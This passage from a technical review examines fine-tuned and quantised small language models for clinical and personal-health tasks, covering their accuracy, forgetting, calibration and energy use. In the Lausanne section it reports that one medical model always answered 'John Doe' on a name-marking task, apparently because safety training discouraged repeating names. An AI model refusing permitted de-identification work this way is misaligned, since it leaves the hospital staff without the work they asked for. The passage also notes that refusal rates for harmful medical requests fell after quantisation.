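The scheduler is still useful if the owner needs the phone during the day. At night it matters mainly when charging would otherwise take too long. Qwen's 6.4 hours might not fit into a short night, but Gemma's 4 hours usually would.

### What the health assistant's scores measure

After the three months, each student's model answered questions in five categories: activity summaries, goal adjustments, habit coaching, explanations of measurements, and plans. GPT-5.5 scored the answers from 0 to 5. Answers that scored at least 4 counted as strong, meaning they drew on the student's records, addressed the question directly and gave safe, useful suggestions. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the base model in all five categories, with the clearest gains in goal adjustments and plans.

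GPT-5.5 had also written the templates, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own wording. A supplementary test used a different judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,600 questions from one student's data. Fine-tuning improved the scores in four of the five categories. It also worked better than giving the base model two example answers or an extra instruction, and combining fine-tuning with the examples worked best. The test supports the choice of fine-tuning but covers only one student. The team also trained and ran the models on a computer with an Nvidia graphics card, not on a phone.

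Claude's scoring scheme awarded two points for reporting the records accurately, two for agreeing with the reference answer and one for completing the task. The reference answer is a filled-in template. The main limitation is that a model can get full marks by repeating the supplied statistics in the expected form, whether or not the template contains good advice.

Some of that advice has little basis in the data. One question is how far the student should run the next morning, given the recent step counts, and the reference answer is 1.5 to 2 km. The supplied statistics don't show whether the student ever runs or has an injury or heart condition. Another answer says, based on daily totals of steps and calories, that the student has done more than light movement, but a lot of walking spread over the day could produce similar totals.

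The trends also depend on how many days are counted. Two of the published examples have the same peak of 15,461 steps and seem to describe the same student. The increase is 43% in the example that uses four days of records and 78% in the one that uses three. A model trained to repeat either number would score well, although the difference comes from the choice of period and not from the student's health.

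The phone had already calculated every statistic in these answers, so an ordinary program could have displayed the completed template. A language model becomes useful when students ask questions in their own words, but the 1,600 test questions came from the same template-based dataset as the training questions. The team reports no doctors' ratings of the answers and no comparison of how students with and without the assistant slept and exercised. The trial would have needed one of these to support a claim about health advice.

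An ethics board approved the trial, and the students gave informed consent. Their raw watch records stayed on their phones, as designed. However, the team published the 224,000 completed question-answer pairs, with random numbers in place of names. The pairs include exact step counts, so the students had less privacy than someone who only uses the app.

### Predicting what people report about themselves

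A harder test is to predict something that isn't already in the input. *HealthSLM-Bench* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine small models could estimate people's fatigue, stress, sleep quality and other conditions from up to 14 days of wearable data. It compared most of the predictions with people's own reports, which are subjective but, unlike a template, can contradict the model's predictions.

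Wang and colleagues trained all nine models, which had between 1 and 4 billion weights, on Nvidia A100 server cards in about 7 hours. They then reduced the weights of two of the fine-tuned models to 4 bits each and ran the models on an iPhone 15 Pro Max. Averaged over ten examples, TinyLlama took 1.8 seconds per answer and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini took 7.6 seconds. This test shows that a small health model can run on a phone, but not that it can be fine-tuned there on its owner's data, because the phone did no training.

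Fine-tuning raised TinyLlama's accuracy at predicting fatigue, which people rated from 1 to 5, from 51.2% to 63.2%. This gain may be less promising than it looks, because some ratings were much more common than others, and Wang and colleagues found that on several tasks the models tended to predict only the most common answers.

They therefore also calculated the macro-F1 score, which gives rare and common answers equal weight. For each answer, F1 combines precision *P* (the share of the model's predictions of that answer that were correct) with recall *R* (the share of its actual cases that the model found):

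F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

In one series of fine-tuning runs, Qwen2 with 1.5 billion weights predicted fatigue levels with an accuracy of 63.2% and a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the five levels) of 15.5%. A model that always predicted the same level would get exactly these scores if 63.2% of people reported that level. Its recall for that level would be 100% and its precision 63.2%, giving an F1 of 77.5%. Its F1 for each of the other four levels would be zero, so the average would be 15.5%. Such a model would be useless for detecting when someone is unusually tired.

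Wang and colleagues tried to correct this by duplicating the rare cases in the training data. The models then predicted a wider range of answers, but Qwen2's accuracy on fatigue fell to 0.7%. The best macro-F1 for fatigue among the nine models rose only from 18.4% to 19.6%.

Even these results may overstate performance somewhat. Wang and colleagues shuffled the 14-day records before dividing them into training and test sets, so data from the same person could appear in both. The dataset that supplied the fatigue ratings covered only 16 people. A model meant for new patients would need to be tested on people whose data it had never seen.

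## Fine-tuning on a hospital's own graphics cards

Most fine-tuning on real clinical text has run on machines larger than phones. Hou, Bert and colleagues (*Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, 2025) trained a model inside University Hospital Erlangen in Germany to write letters for its radiation oncology department. These letters tell patients or other doctors about the diagnosis, history and planned treatment. The team used 14,479 letters from 2010 to 2023 and kept the patients' and doctors' names.

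### From a hospital workstation to a rented card

Hou and colleagues applied QLoRA to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, with adapters of rank 32 on every matrix in the blocks and on the final layer. Training ran for 15,000 steps on texts of up to 2,000 tokens and took about 58 hours and 23 GB of graphics memory. They list two Nvidia A6000 cards with 48 GB each in their methods but mention only one in their discussion. With two cards, each step would have covered eight letters, and training would have gone through every letter about eight times.

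They did not report energy use. An A6000 draws up to 300 watts, so 58 hours would use at most about 17 kWh per card, which is more than a thousand times the capacity of the iPhone 17 Pro's battery.

A gaming card is enough for fine-tuning on shorter texts. Barlow, Chicklore and colleagues (2025), in *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction from [18F]fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT radiology reports*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer card with 24 GB. They also used QLoRA, and processed one report at a time, adding up the gradients of eight reports before each weight update. Their 1,999 training reports averaged 392 tokens, so three passes came to about 2.35 million training tokens, not counting instructions and answers. The longest iPhone run processed the same number in seven hours, but with a 3-billion-weight model. An 8-billion-weight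 model fitted on that phone only when the texts were shorter than most reports. Barlow and colleagues think most UK hospitals are unlikely to have a card like theirs.

Two other clinical studies provide less evidence about what a hospital's own machine can do. In *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B to diagnose radiology cases. "On-device" in the title refers to the models' size. The researchers do not name the training hardware, though they thank a Canadian research-computing organisation for computing resources. They ran the untuned models through cloud services.

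A hospital could probably repeat the smaller of the two training runs. According to Unsloth's *Tutorial* for the training software that the team used, fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b in 4 bits takes 14 GB of graphics memory. The Qwen3.5-35B run would be harder to repeat because the team trained that model in 16 bits, and at that precision its weights alone take 70 GB.

In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) worked with de-identified notes from a cancer hospital in Lahore, Pakistan, but trained their models on an Nvidia A100 server card rented from Google. A hospital that is not allowed to send out even de-identified text could not do the same, although the models were small enough for much cheaper cards.

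### Letters that fill in what the record leaves out

The Erlangen model receives the table at the head of a letter: the date, the author, the recipient, the patient's details, the diagnoses, the history and the planned treatment. It then writes the letter from the salutation to the signatures. Five doctors compared ten of its letters with the originals and rated them from 1 to 4:

| Criterion | Average | Meaning of a 3 |
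|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.9 | minor inaccuracies, irrelevant to the case |
| Completeness | 2.8 | needs up to a minute of changes |
| Local style | 3.3 | significant local content or style |
| Practical benefit | 3.4 | moderate benefit |

The model had learned a good deal about the department. It added the director's name and a senior doctor's title, neither of which was in the input. The department usually wrote its letters the day after a consultation. In a letter dated Monday, 18 February 2019, the model skipped the weekend and put the consultation on the previous Friday.

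The model had also learned the habits of individual doctors. In one doctor's letters, it wrote that the patient had agreed to the treatment if the input table listed a "planned treatment", but it always wrote that the patient needed time to think if the table listed a "recommended treatment".

In the lowest-rated letter, the model guessed wrongly about what a patient had decided. A woman with rectal cancer had refused brachytherapy, which places a radiation source inside the body, but the letter said she had agreed to it and had appointments for the procedure. It also described a gynaecological examination that never took place, and it called the tumour large when the real examination had found one of 2 to 3 cm. The letter still averaged 2.5 over the four criteria, so an average rating can hide an error that would matter a great deal to the patient.

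Hou and colleagues describe the problem as a limited ability to produce content beyond the input. The training data probably makes it worse, because the original letters contain facts from the consultation that the table lacks, and the loss falls whenever the model predicts such a fact correctly. Fine-tuning therefore trains the model to supply the most likely patient decision, even though nothing in the input supports it. Training on more letters of the same kind would make the guesses more accurate, but the model would still be guessing. A doctor could instead add a few words about the patient's decision to the table.

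The PET-CT task avoids this difficulty. PET-CT scans combine a map of the body's sugar use with an X-ray image of its anatomy, and in lung cancer patients they often reveal something unrelated that needs attention, such as a widened aorta. The model has to copy the sentences in the report that describe such findings. Training never rewards an invented sentence, because every correct one is already in the report. Barlow and colleagues found no invented sentences, although they could not check every output.

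It is unclear how much fine-tuning improved the Erlangen letters, because the team did not test an untuned model on them. The team did compare tuned and untuned models on a different task, summarising cases, using the older Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. Fine-tuning raised word overlap with the doctors' summaries from 0.16 to 0.35. The untuned model produced irrelevant text, but it was the version that only continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions. A version made for dialogue would have been a stronger baseline.

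### Choosing a diagnosis from a list

Munim and colleagues compared the same models before and after fine-tuning. They took 207 test cases from Eurorad, the public case library of the European Society of Radiology. Each case contains the patient's history, a written description of the images and a list of possible diagnoses, from which the model picks one.

The training set contained 1,895 older cases. For each case, a larger model from the same family wrote a step-by-step argument, guided by the published expert discussion. The smaller model then learned to produce such arguments.

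| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 84.1% | 87.9% |

Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights also reached 86.5%, without any fine-tuning.

Part of the gain for gpt-oss-20b may come from a change in how the team obtained its final answers. Before fine-tuning, the team took a majority vote over three answers. After fine-tuning, they had the model follow 13 deliberately different lines of reasoning and took the most common answer. The team chose this procedure after trying several settings on a "validation set", but the paper describes only a training set and a test set.

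The Qwen comparison is cleaner, with three answers per case both times. The fine-tuned model solved 13 cases that the original had missed. Its total rose by only eight, so it must have lost about five that the original got right. By the significance test that Munim and colleagues use, 13 gains against five losses could be chance. (Their breakdown of errors lists two fewer wrong answers, which would make the gain significant.)

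The test cases were not in the fine-tuning data, because they date from 2025 and the training cases are older. Munim and colleagues state that the test cases also postdate the original training of every model in the study. The study's first version, by Munim, Ma and colleagues (2025), tested only one small model, gpt-oss. The newer Qwen and Gemma models may have seen text from 2025, so the claim is less certain for them.

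Similarity between training and test cases is a subtler problem. The fine-tuned Qwen model was the only one to solve two of the test cases, a rare bone cancer and a rare tendon infection, and its training set contained close counterparts of both. Munim and colleagues acknowledge that the gain from fine-tuning partly reflects such matches. A model that can recall rare diseases from a hospital's archive may still be useful there, but the gain will probably be smaller for diseases missing from the archive.

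The team used another language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to sort 358 errors from 11 models into five categories. It labelled 87.2% of them "plausible", but that category covers any wrong diagnosis from the supplied list, which the models were told to choose from. A plausible error could still mean missing a cancer. The team had not completed a human check of the grading, and the breakdown excludes the fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b.

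### The same model at another hospital

All these scores come from data much like the training data. Barlow and colleagues also tested their model on reports from the Royal Free Hospital, elsewhere in London, without further training:

| | Home centre | Royal Free |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting reports with a relevant finding, macro-F1 | 0.917 | 0.790 |
| Extracting the relevant sentences, F1 | 0.754 | 0.522 |
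| Share of relevant sentences found | 72% | 47% |
| Average report length | 406 tokens | 570 tokens |
| Reports with a relevant finding | 42% | 62% |

The sentence scores are somewhat too low for both hospitals, since a correct sentence counts as wrong if the model starts or ends it in a different place. The drop is still large for two hospitals that share a city, a language, a type of scan and a disease. Barlow and colleagues suspect that differences in reporting style caused it. Doctors at the home centre put the most important findings first, while those at the Royal Free go through the body from head to legs. The Royal Free reports are also longer and mention more findings, which may explain why the model raised more false alarms there. If reporting style is the cause, a hospital could see the same drop after adopting a new reporting template, even if it kept the same model.

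The Lahore study tested transfer in both directions. Six clinicians labelled 200 notes from the Pakistani hospital, of which the team used 120 for training, 20 for adjusting settings and 60 for testing. Hasheminasab and colleagues then fine-tuned four medical models with 107 to 354 million weights, once on public collections of US notes and once on the Lahore notes. In one task, the models marked treatments, tests and medical problems in the text. In another, they marked nine kinds of detail, mostly about medication, such as the drug, its dose and its side effects. The last task was answering questions about a note. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

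| Task and measure | US training, US test | US training, Lahore test | Lahore training, Lahore test | Lahore training, US test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of term, F1 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Nine kinds of detail, F1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Questions, word overlap | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.48 |

Local training helped every model in Lahore. Compared with training on US notes, it raised F1 by 7 to 20 points and word overlap by 27 to 50 points. The same models did badly on US notes, where they scored 27 to 47 points below models with US training. (Two of the four models have identical scores behind the 0.78, probably because of a copying error.)

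Hasheminasab and colleagues attribute the poor results in Lahore to medical models being trained mainly on data from rich countries. That may be part of the cause, but it does not explain why the locally trained models failed on US notes, which resemble the text they were first trained on. Different teams also labelled the two collections, and a model trained on one team's rules for where a term begins and ends loses points under another team's rules, even if it finds the right term.

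The Lahore notes do not seem inherently harder than the US notes. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, marked the three kinds of term with an F1 of 0.91 on the Lahore notes and 0.77 on the US notes, without fine-tuning on either. It beat every locally trained model on that task; the best of them reached 0.83. Three of the four local models did better than GPT-3.5 on the nine kinds of detail, and all four did better on questions. Using GPT-3.5 also meant sending the notes to OpenAI.

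Fine-tuning on 120 labelled notes was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy on marking terms. It took one to three hours per task on the rented card, so the main burden was the time clinicians spent labelling the notes. The London study did not retrain its model on Royal Free reports, so it is unclear whether a similarly small sample would have closed the gap there.

### Forgetting

Training on one kind of text can also damage abilities that the text does not exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the training examples, so it does not penalize a weight change that improves those predictions but harms another ability, such as following an instruction to answer in one sentence.

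*MeditronFO* (2026) describes medical versions of six open models and compares each with its original on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. The score fell by 20.0 points for Gemma 3 27B, 20.5 for Apertus 70B and 31.4 for Apertus 8B, but only 5.5 for EuroLLM 22B. A single score can vary by about 4 points either way by chance.

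The loss came partly from the "teacher" model that wrote the training answers, not only from the medical subject matter. Using a different teacher recovered about a third of the loss. Fine-tuned models also pick up the form of their training answers, which can conflict with what a user asks for.

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), by contrast, found no catastrophic forgetting in clinical models on German tests of general knowledge, science, arithmetic and everyday reasoning, and in several cases found a small improvement. But none of those tests measures how well a model follows formatting instructions, where most of the loss in *MeditronFO* occurred. A hospital that checks a fine-tuned model only with exam questions could therefore miss the damage until staff ask for a list of medicines and get paragraphs instead.

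One remedy is to mix the specialised model with a general one. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, did this for two models with the same structure, Llama 3.1 Instruct and a clinical Llama that they had trained on medical literature and hospital notes. In the simplest version, every weight of the new model is an average,

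θ = (1 − α)θ_clinical + αθ_general,

where α sets the share of the general model. If a weight is 0.2 in the clinical model and 0.4 in the general one, α = 0.7 gives 0.34. Lyu and colleagues got their best results with a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

| Model | Following instructions (IFEval) | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 0.224 | 0.690 |
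| General | 0.525 | 0.685 |
| Mixed, 70% general | 0.517 | 0.697 |

Producing nine such mixtures took 40 minutes on one server card and needed no training. Forgetting does not fully explain the clinical model's low score, because its developers started from a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions.

A hospital that uses LoRA can try the straight-line version with even less effort. Its fine-tuned matrix is *W* + *BA*, and averaging this with the original *W* gives

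(1 − α)(*W* + *BA*) + α*W* = *W* + (1 − α)*BA*.

Mixing the fine-tuned model with its own base model therefore just shrinks the adapter. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, and a smaller adapter may also weaken what the model has learned from the hospital's records. If mixing does not work, staff can switch the adapter off for every task except the one it was trained for.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

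A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the diagnoses to which it gives a probability of 90% should be correct. If only 75% are, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. To measure calibration, researchers usually group the answers by confidence, calculate this gap for each group and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

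Fine-tuning can worsen calibration because the loss falls as the model becomes more confident in a correct answer, even when the answer stays the same. Raising the probability of a correct training answer from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces its loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Training repeatedly on the same few records can push these probabilities close to 1 without improving the model's performance on new cases.

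None of the four hospital studies measured calibration. The nearest evidence is how often repeated answers agreed in the study by Munim and colleagues. For the fine-tuned Qwen model, the majority answer was right in 182 of 207 cases, and at least one of the three answers was right in 193. In the 11 cases where at least one answer was right but the majority was not, the answers disagreed, which could have warned a doctor. In the remaining 14 cases, all three answers were wrong, and Munim and colleagues do not report how many were identical.

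Agreement between a model's repeated answers can also be meaningless. The untuned Gemma 4 gave the same answer three times in every case, including the 28 it got wrong, because its settings allowed no variation. A doctor who took three matching answers as a sign of certainty would have trusted all 28 wrong answers.

Overconfidence is harder to notice in written text because it usually comes without a probability. In the Erlangen letter about the woman with rectal cancer, the invented consent reads just like the diagnosis copied from her record. Hou and colleagues require a doctor to check every letter and estimate that this could take a minute or less in most cases. The check works only if the doctor remembers the consultation or has notes of it, because the table given to the model does not contain the patient's decision.

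## Lausanne University Hospital's test of small models, and the cheaper alternatives

The studies in Erlangen and London fine-tuned models with 8 billion weights on graphics cards that many hospitals lack. In September 2026, Xu and colleagues reported what Lausanne University Hospital could do with its three old cards without fine-tuning a large model. They tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion weights on the hospital's own French records, using instructions alone (zero-shot). Four were general-purpose (Mistral Small, Phi4, Falcon3 and Llama 3.1), and two were Meditron3 models, medical versions of Llama 3.1 and Phi4.

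### Seven tasks on French records

| Task | Test data | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Find two planted sentences | 500 discharge letters | F1 of 99.8% |
| Mark identifying details | 3,687 records | macro-F1 of 0.34 |
| Find side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 400 discharge letters | macro-F1 of 0.35 |
| Translate into English | 20 discharge letters | clinicians satisfied with three models |
| Summarise for doctors | 40 discharge letters | word overlap of 0.17, after a penalty for length |
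| Rewrite for patients | 14 discharge letters | no model's text easier to read than the original |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatments | 10 neurology cases | clinicians not satisfied with any model |

For the first task, the team hid the sentences "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple" in half of the letters and asked what colour the dinosaur was. Llama 3.1, one of the two smallest models, almost always answered correctly. The answer appears word for word in the text, and nothing else in a discharge letter resembles it. Scores dropped sharply when a task required medical judgement or a long, precisely formatted answer.

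Translation was the most useful of the harder tasks. Clinicians were satisfied with the translations by Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small, and found no invented content in Mistral Small's 20 letters. Meditron3-Phi4 hallucinated information that was not in the original in 11 of 20 letters (55%), while Phi4, the general model it is based on, did so in two. Xu and colleagues blame Meditron's fine-tuning, which cut outputs off at 1,000 tokens, although that would explain incomplete translations better than invented facts.

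The hospital would have made a different choice if it had relied on an automatic score. The team also used a computer to compare the meaning of each translation with that of the original. Phi4 ranked first on this measure, but the clinicians rated it only as neutral.

The models were already dated when the study appeared. The newest, Mistral Small, came out in January 2025. Gemma 4, a later open model, did well on the radiology cases that Munim and colleagues used, but those were in English and came with a list of possible answers, so it is unclear how much better a current model would do on Lausanne's neurology cases.

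### Names, dates and a much smaller model

Hospitals remove identifying details before they share records for research. In Lausanne, the models had to mark names, dates, times, ID numbers, ages, telephone numbers and addresses. They were scored by macro-F1, which weights all categories equally, so the 25 ID numbers in the test count as much as the 1,336 dates. The best large models scored 0.34, while a small RoBERTa model that the hospital had fine-tuned earlier scored 0.94.

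The two figures seem to come from different formulas. The large models' totals match the sum of the seven category scores divided by eight, perhaps because the paper mentions eight categories but lists only seven. RoBERTa's total matches an average weighted by category frequency. A plain average of the seven scores gives 0.39 for Phi4, the best of the large models, and 0.90 for RoBERTa, so the gap is still very large.

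Some of the gap probably has little to do with understanding. Five of the six large models scored zero on names, although Falcon3 reached 0.90 on dates. One of the five, the smaller Meditron3, always answered "John Doe". Xu and colleagues suspect that its safety training discourages it from repeating real names, and they expect a few examples in the prompt would help the models considerably.

RoBERTa is an encoder, a type of model that reads the whole text at once and assigns a label to every token, such as "name" or "none". It does not write text, so it can overlook a patient's name but cannot invent one. The Lausanne version started from CamemBERT, a French model with at most about 340 million weights, and learned from 3,010 documents that people had annotated. (Xu and colleagues do not state whether any of these were also among the test records, which would flatter the score.)

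At 16 bytes per weight, training all of CamemBERT takes at most 5.4 GB, not counting activations, which fits easily on one of the hospital's 24 GB cards. Lausanne therefore had enough computing power to fine-tune a small model. QLoRA on an 8-billion-weight model might also have fitted, since Barlow and colleagues did this on a card with the same amount of memory. However, Lausanne's older cards might not run the same software.

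A comparison from Lisbon had a similar result. In *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, Elvas and Carvalho (2026) ran five models on a laptop without a separate graphics card to mark diagnoses, symptoms, medicines and five other kinds of detail in Portuguese hospital reports. MediAlbertina, an encoder with 1.5 billion weights that others had already fine-tuned for this kind of task, found 97 of the 149 details. Four Llama models with 3 or 8 billion weights, given instructions and two examples, each found 11 to 13.

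MediAlbertina processed all the reports in 79 seconds, whereas the Llama models took 30 minutes to two hours. An encoder labels every token in one forward pass, but a generative model writes its list of findings one token at a time.

The test covered only 20 reports, but the 95% confidence interval for MediAlbertina's F1 score (0.34 to 0.54) lies above those of all the Llama models, the highest of which ends at 0.22. The encoder was still far from reliable, since about two-thirds of the details it marked were wrong. The test also compared a fine-tuned model with untuned ones, so it does not show that encoders would beat a Llama model fine-tuned on the same labels.

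### Lang1: small to run, expensive to make

Small models can also predict what will happen to a patient. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Lang1 from scratch at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York. They trained it on 80 billion tokens of hospital notes, along with general text from the internet, then fine-tuned it on five tasks, including predicting death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and refusal of an insurance claim.

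The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing gives 50%. The averages over the five tasks were:

| Model | Weights | Fine-tuned on the tasks | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | 1 billion | yes | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | yes, with LoRA | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | no | 72.5% |
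| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | yes | 72.4% |

Lang1 outperformed a model 671 times as large mostly because it was fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, it did little better than chance on these tasks, and sometimes worse. The comparison with Llama 3.2 is better evidence of the value of hospital notes, because both models have about a billion weights and both were fine-tuned on the tasks. Lang1 scored almost 13 points higher.

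Most hospitals could not repeat this training. It took about 30 days on 64 of Nvidia's H100 server cards, which Jiang and colleagues price at about $180,000, and few hospitals have 80 billion tokens of notes. But they may not need a model this large. NYUTron, an older encoder from the same hospital group with 109 million weights, had a slightly lower average on the five tasks, though it needs a separate fine-tuned copy for each task.

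A hospital might also borrow such a model from another hospital. Jiang and colleagues tested Lang1 on predicting readmissions at a Boston hospital, and the version fine-tuned in New York scored only 1.2 points below the one fine-tuned on Boston data. Performance dropped far more when Barlow and colleagues moved a model between two London hospitals, but that model had to copy exact sentences, which probably depends more on how doctors write.

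### Returning approved answers

Clinicians can approve answers to some clinical questions in advance, so no new text has to be written for each patient. Patients about to have a tooth removed, for example, tend to ask the same things. Sato, Nagata and colleagues (2026) built a system called LENOHA on this principle, described in *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication*. Clinicians compiled about 4,000 questions on tooth extraction and 1,600 on gastroscopy, an examination of the stomach with a camera.

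The system works in three steps:

1. An encoder with 0.56 billion weights turns the patient's question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done the same for every stored question.
2. The program compares the new vector *a* with each stored vector *b* by their cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|). For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical directions give 1.
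3. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the patient receives the approved answer word for word. Otherwise the program treats the message as small talk and passes it to a generative model with 8 billion weights.

To change the advice, a clinician edits the stored answer. The clinic needs no training run and no patient records.

Sato and colleagues tested the system on 400 artificial messages, half of them clinical questions, and it routed 393 correctly. Three of the seven errors were clinical questions misclassified as small talk, including one about numbness in the tongue or lips after the procedure. The generative model would have answered these without any approved text. The test measured only whether the system recognised a question as clinical, not whether it then picked the right answer, and an approved answer to a different question could mislead a patient. No patients have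 used the system yet.

On a consumer graphics card, a lookup used 2.23 milliwatt-hours (8 joules) and took a tenth of a second. A small-talk reply used 168 milliwatt-hours (606 joules) and took 8.5 seconds. The reply used 75 times as much energy on a different task, but a generative model of the same size would probably use at least as much on a medical answer, which is usually longer than small talk.

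### Models that others have trained

A clinic that needs free-text answers can download a finished medical model and run it without any training of its own.

*MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) describes two such models from the cryptocurrency company Tether, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They learned from worked answers written by a medical model with 235 billion weights. The developers then rewarded them for correct answers and penalised them for very long ones. On seven sets of medical questions, the 4-billion-weight model averaged 70.5%, compared with 63.1% for the Qwen3 model it started from and 70.0% for Google's 27-billion-weight MedGemma.

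The 4-billion-parameter model ran on a OnePlus 13 phone in 4 GB of memory, but took 105 seconds per answer, compared with about 9 seconds on an Apple laptop. The model's training text was mostly English, and the tests were exam questions and written health conversations, so the scores are weak evidence of how it would handle French discharge letters.

Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, adapted a model for clinics in Uganda without reliable internet. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights on a rented A100 server card in less than two hours. Of the 27,000 training examples, 60% came from 50 case templates the team wrote for diseases common in East Africa, and the rest came from public exam questions. The finished model runs offline on a laptop with 8 GB of memory and takes 40 to 60 seconds for each stage of a consultation.

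Aletheia put the correct diagnosis first in eight of ten test cases and among its first three suggestions in all ten. With so few cases, the true rate of correct first suggestions could be from 49% to 94%. The test cases also came from the same templates as the training data, so they show little about how the model would perform on patients whose symptoms don't fit a template. Only 20% of the model's answers matched the expected ones when it recommended medical tests.

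The developers used a separate program to block requests for drug doses or prescriptions, rather than relying on the model to refuse dangerous questions. The program checks the clinician's text before the model runs. It looks for both a request and a hazard, so that a note about a dose the patient has already received can pass. It handled all 21 test messages correctly. Walusimbi and colleagues point out that such a block keeps working when someone replaces or retrains the model.

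### What 4-bit storage costs in accuracy

MedPsy and Aletheia both fit on small machines because their weights take up about 4 bits each. For MedPsy, Vitabile and colleagues measured the effect on a score that combines exam questions with health conversations:

| Storage format | 4-billion model, size | 4-billion model, change in score | 1.7-billion model, size | 1.7-billion model, change in score |
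|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 8.3 GB | – | 3.8 GB | – |
| 8 bits | 4.4 GB | −0.2 points | 2.1 GB | 0.0 |
| 4 bits | 2.6 GB | −0.8 | 1.2 GB | −0.7 |
| Smallest 3-bit format | 1.8 GB | −5.6 | 0.85 GB | −12.5 |

Storing the weights at 4 bits lowered exam averages by less than a point, but the smallest 3-bit format lowered them severely, especially for the smaller model. The small loss at 4 bits depended on careful rounding. The developers first ran sample text through the model to find which weights mattered most, then stored those more accurately. Without this step, the smaller model's exam average fell by 2.0 points instead of 0.5.

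Other tests of 4-bit medical models mostly found small losses too. *Medmarks* (2026) reports a small but consistent penalty for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a similar Qwen3 model answered 95.1% of questions about hospital records correctly with 16-bit weights and 94.1% with 4-bit weights. The 4-bit version reduced memory use from 61.8 to 20.5 GB.

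These results weaken the case for leaving larger quantised models out of the Lausanne study. Xu and colleagues did so to keep the comparison simple, and ran all six models unquantised. By memory alone, the 4-bit Qwen3 model would fit on a single Lausanne card. So would Phi4, which took 10.9 GB in *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025) and lost 2 percentage points on one task. The study is therefore weaker evidence about the best model a hospital with old cards can run than about these six models in their original format.

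Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and found that 4-bit storage reduced scores on medical exam questions by up to 19.7%. But the largest drop was from 21.3% to 17.1% correct on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. A model that does worse than guessing probably has trouble giving its answer in the expected form, so the drop may be weak evidence about its medical knowledge.

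The Lausanne test's result for open-ended health conversations is more worrying. After quantisation, the score of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights fell from 0.494 to 0.380, although its score on one set of exam questions hardly changed. But each model graded its own answers, so quantisation may have altered the grading as well as the answers. MedPsy's 4-billion-weight model lost only one point on the same kind of conversation when a separate model graded the answers.

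Quantisation can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 refused 37.3% of 450 harmful medical requests at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits, while its exam scores barely changed. Fine-tuning did not reliably restore lost accuracy. When Twagirayezu and Mitra used QLoRA to train the five 4-bit models on 1,000 questions from a US medical exam, all five scored lower on that exam than their 16-bit originals.

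Storing a model's weights with more bits is usually, but not always, safer. Twagirayezu and Mitra recommend 8-bit storage, which lowered scores on exam questions by at most 1.9%. In the Finnish study, however, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights scored 95.3% at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and only 65.1% at 8 bits. Rounding alone cannot easily explain why the 8-bit version did worse than the 4-bit one, so the 8-bit software is a more likely cause. A hospital therefore has to test the exact model file and software it plans to use.

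### Energy for training and for answers

For a clinic with a limited power supply, running the model soon matters more than fine-tuning it. One of the personal adapters that Geyko and colleagues trained on an iPhone took 26.2 kJ. The same energy would pay for the following numbers of replies:

| Type of reply | Energy per reply | Replies for 26.2 kJ |
|---|---|---|
| Approved answer, LENOHA on a graphics card | 8 J | about 3,300 |
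| MedPsy 4B on a laptop | 232 J | 113 |
| MedPsy 4B on a phone | 508 J | 52 |
| Small talk, 8-billion model on a graphics card | 606 J | 43 |
| Qwen3 4B on a laptop | 917 J | 29 |

The figures come from different devices, models and measuring methods, so they give only an order of magnitude. Vitabile and colleagues estimated the laptop's energy from its chip's average power and the typical answering time, and they tested the phone on only three questions. The table also leaves out the server training that produced the models.

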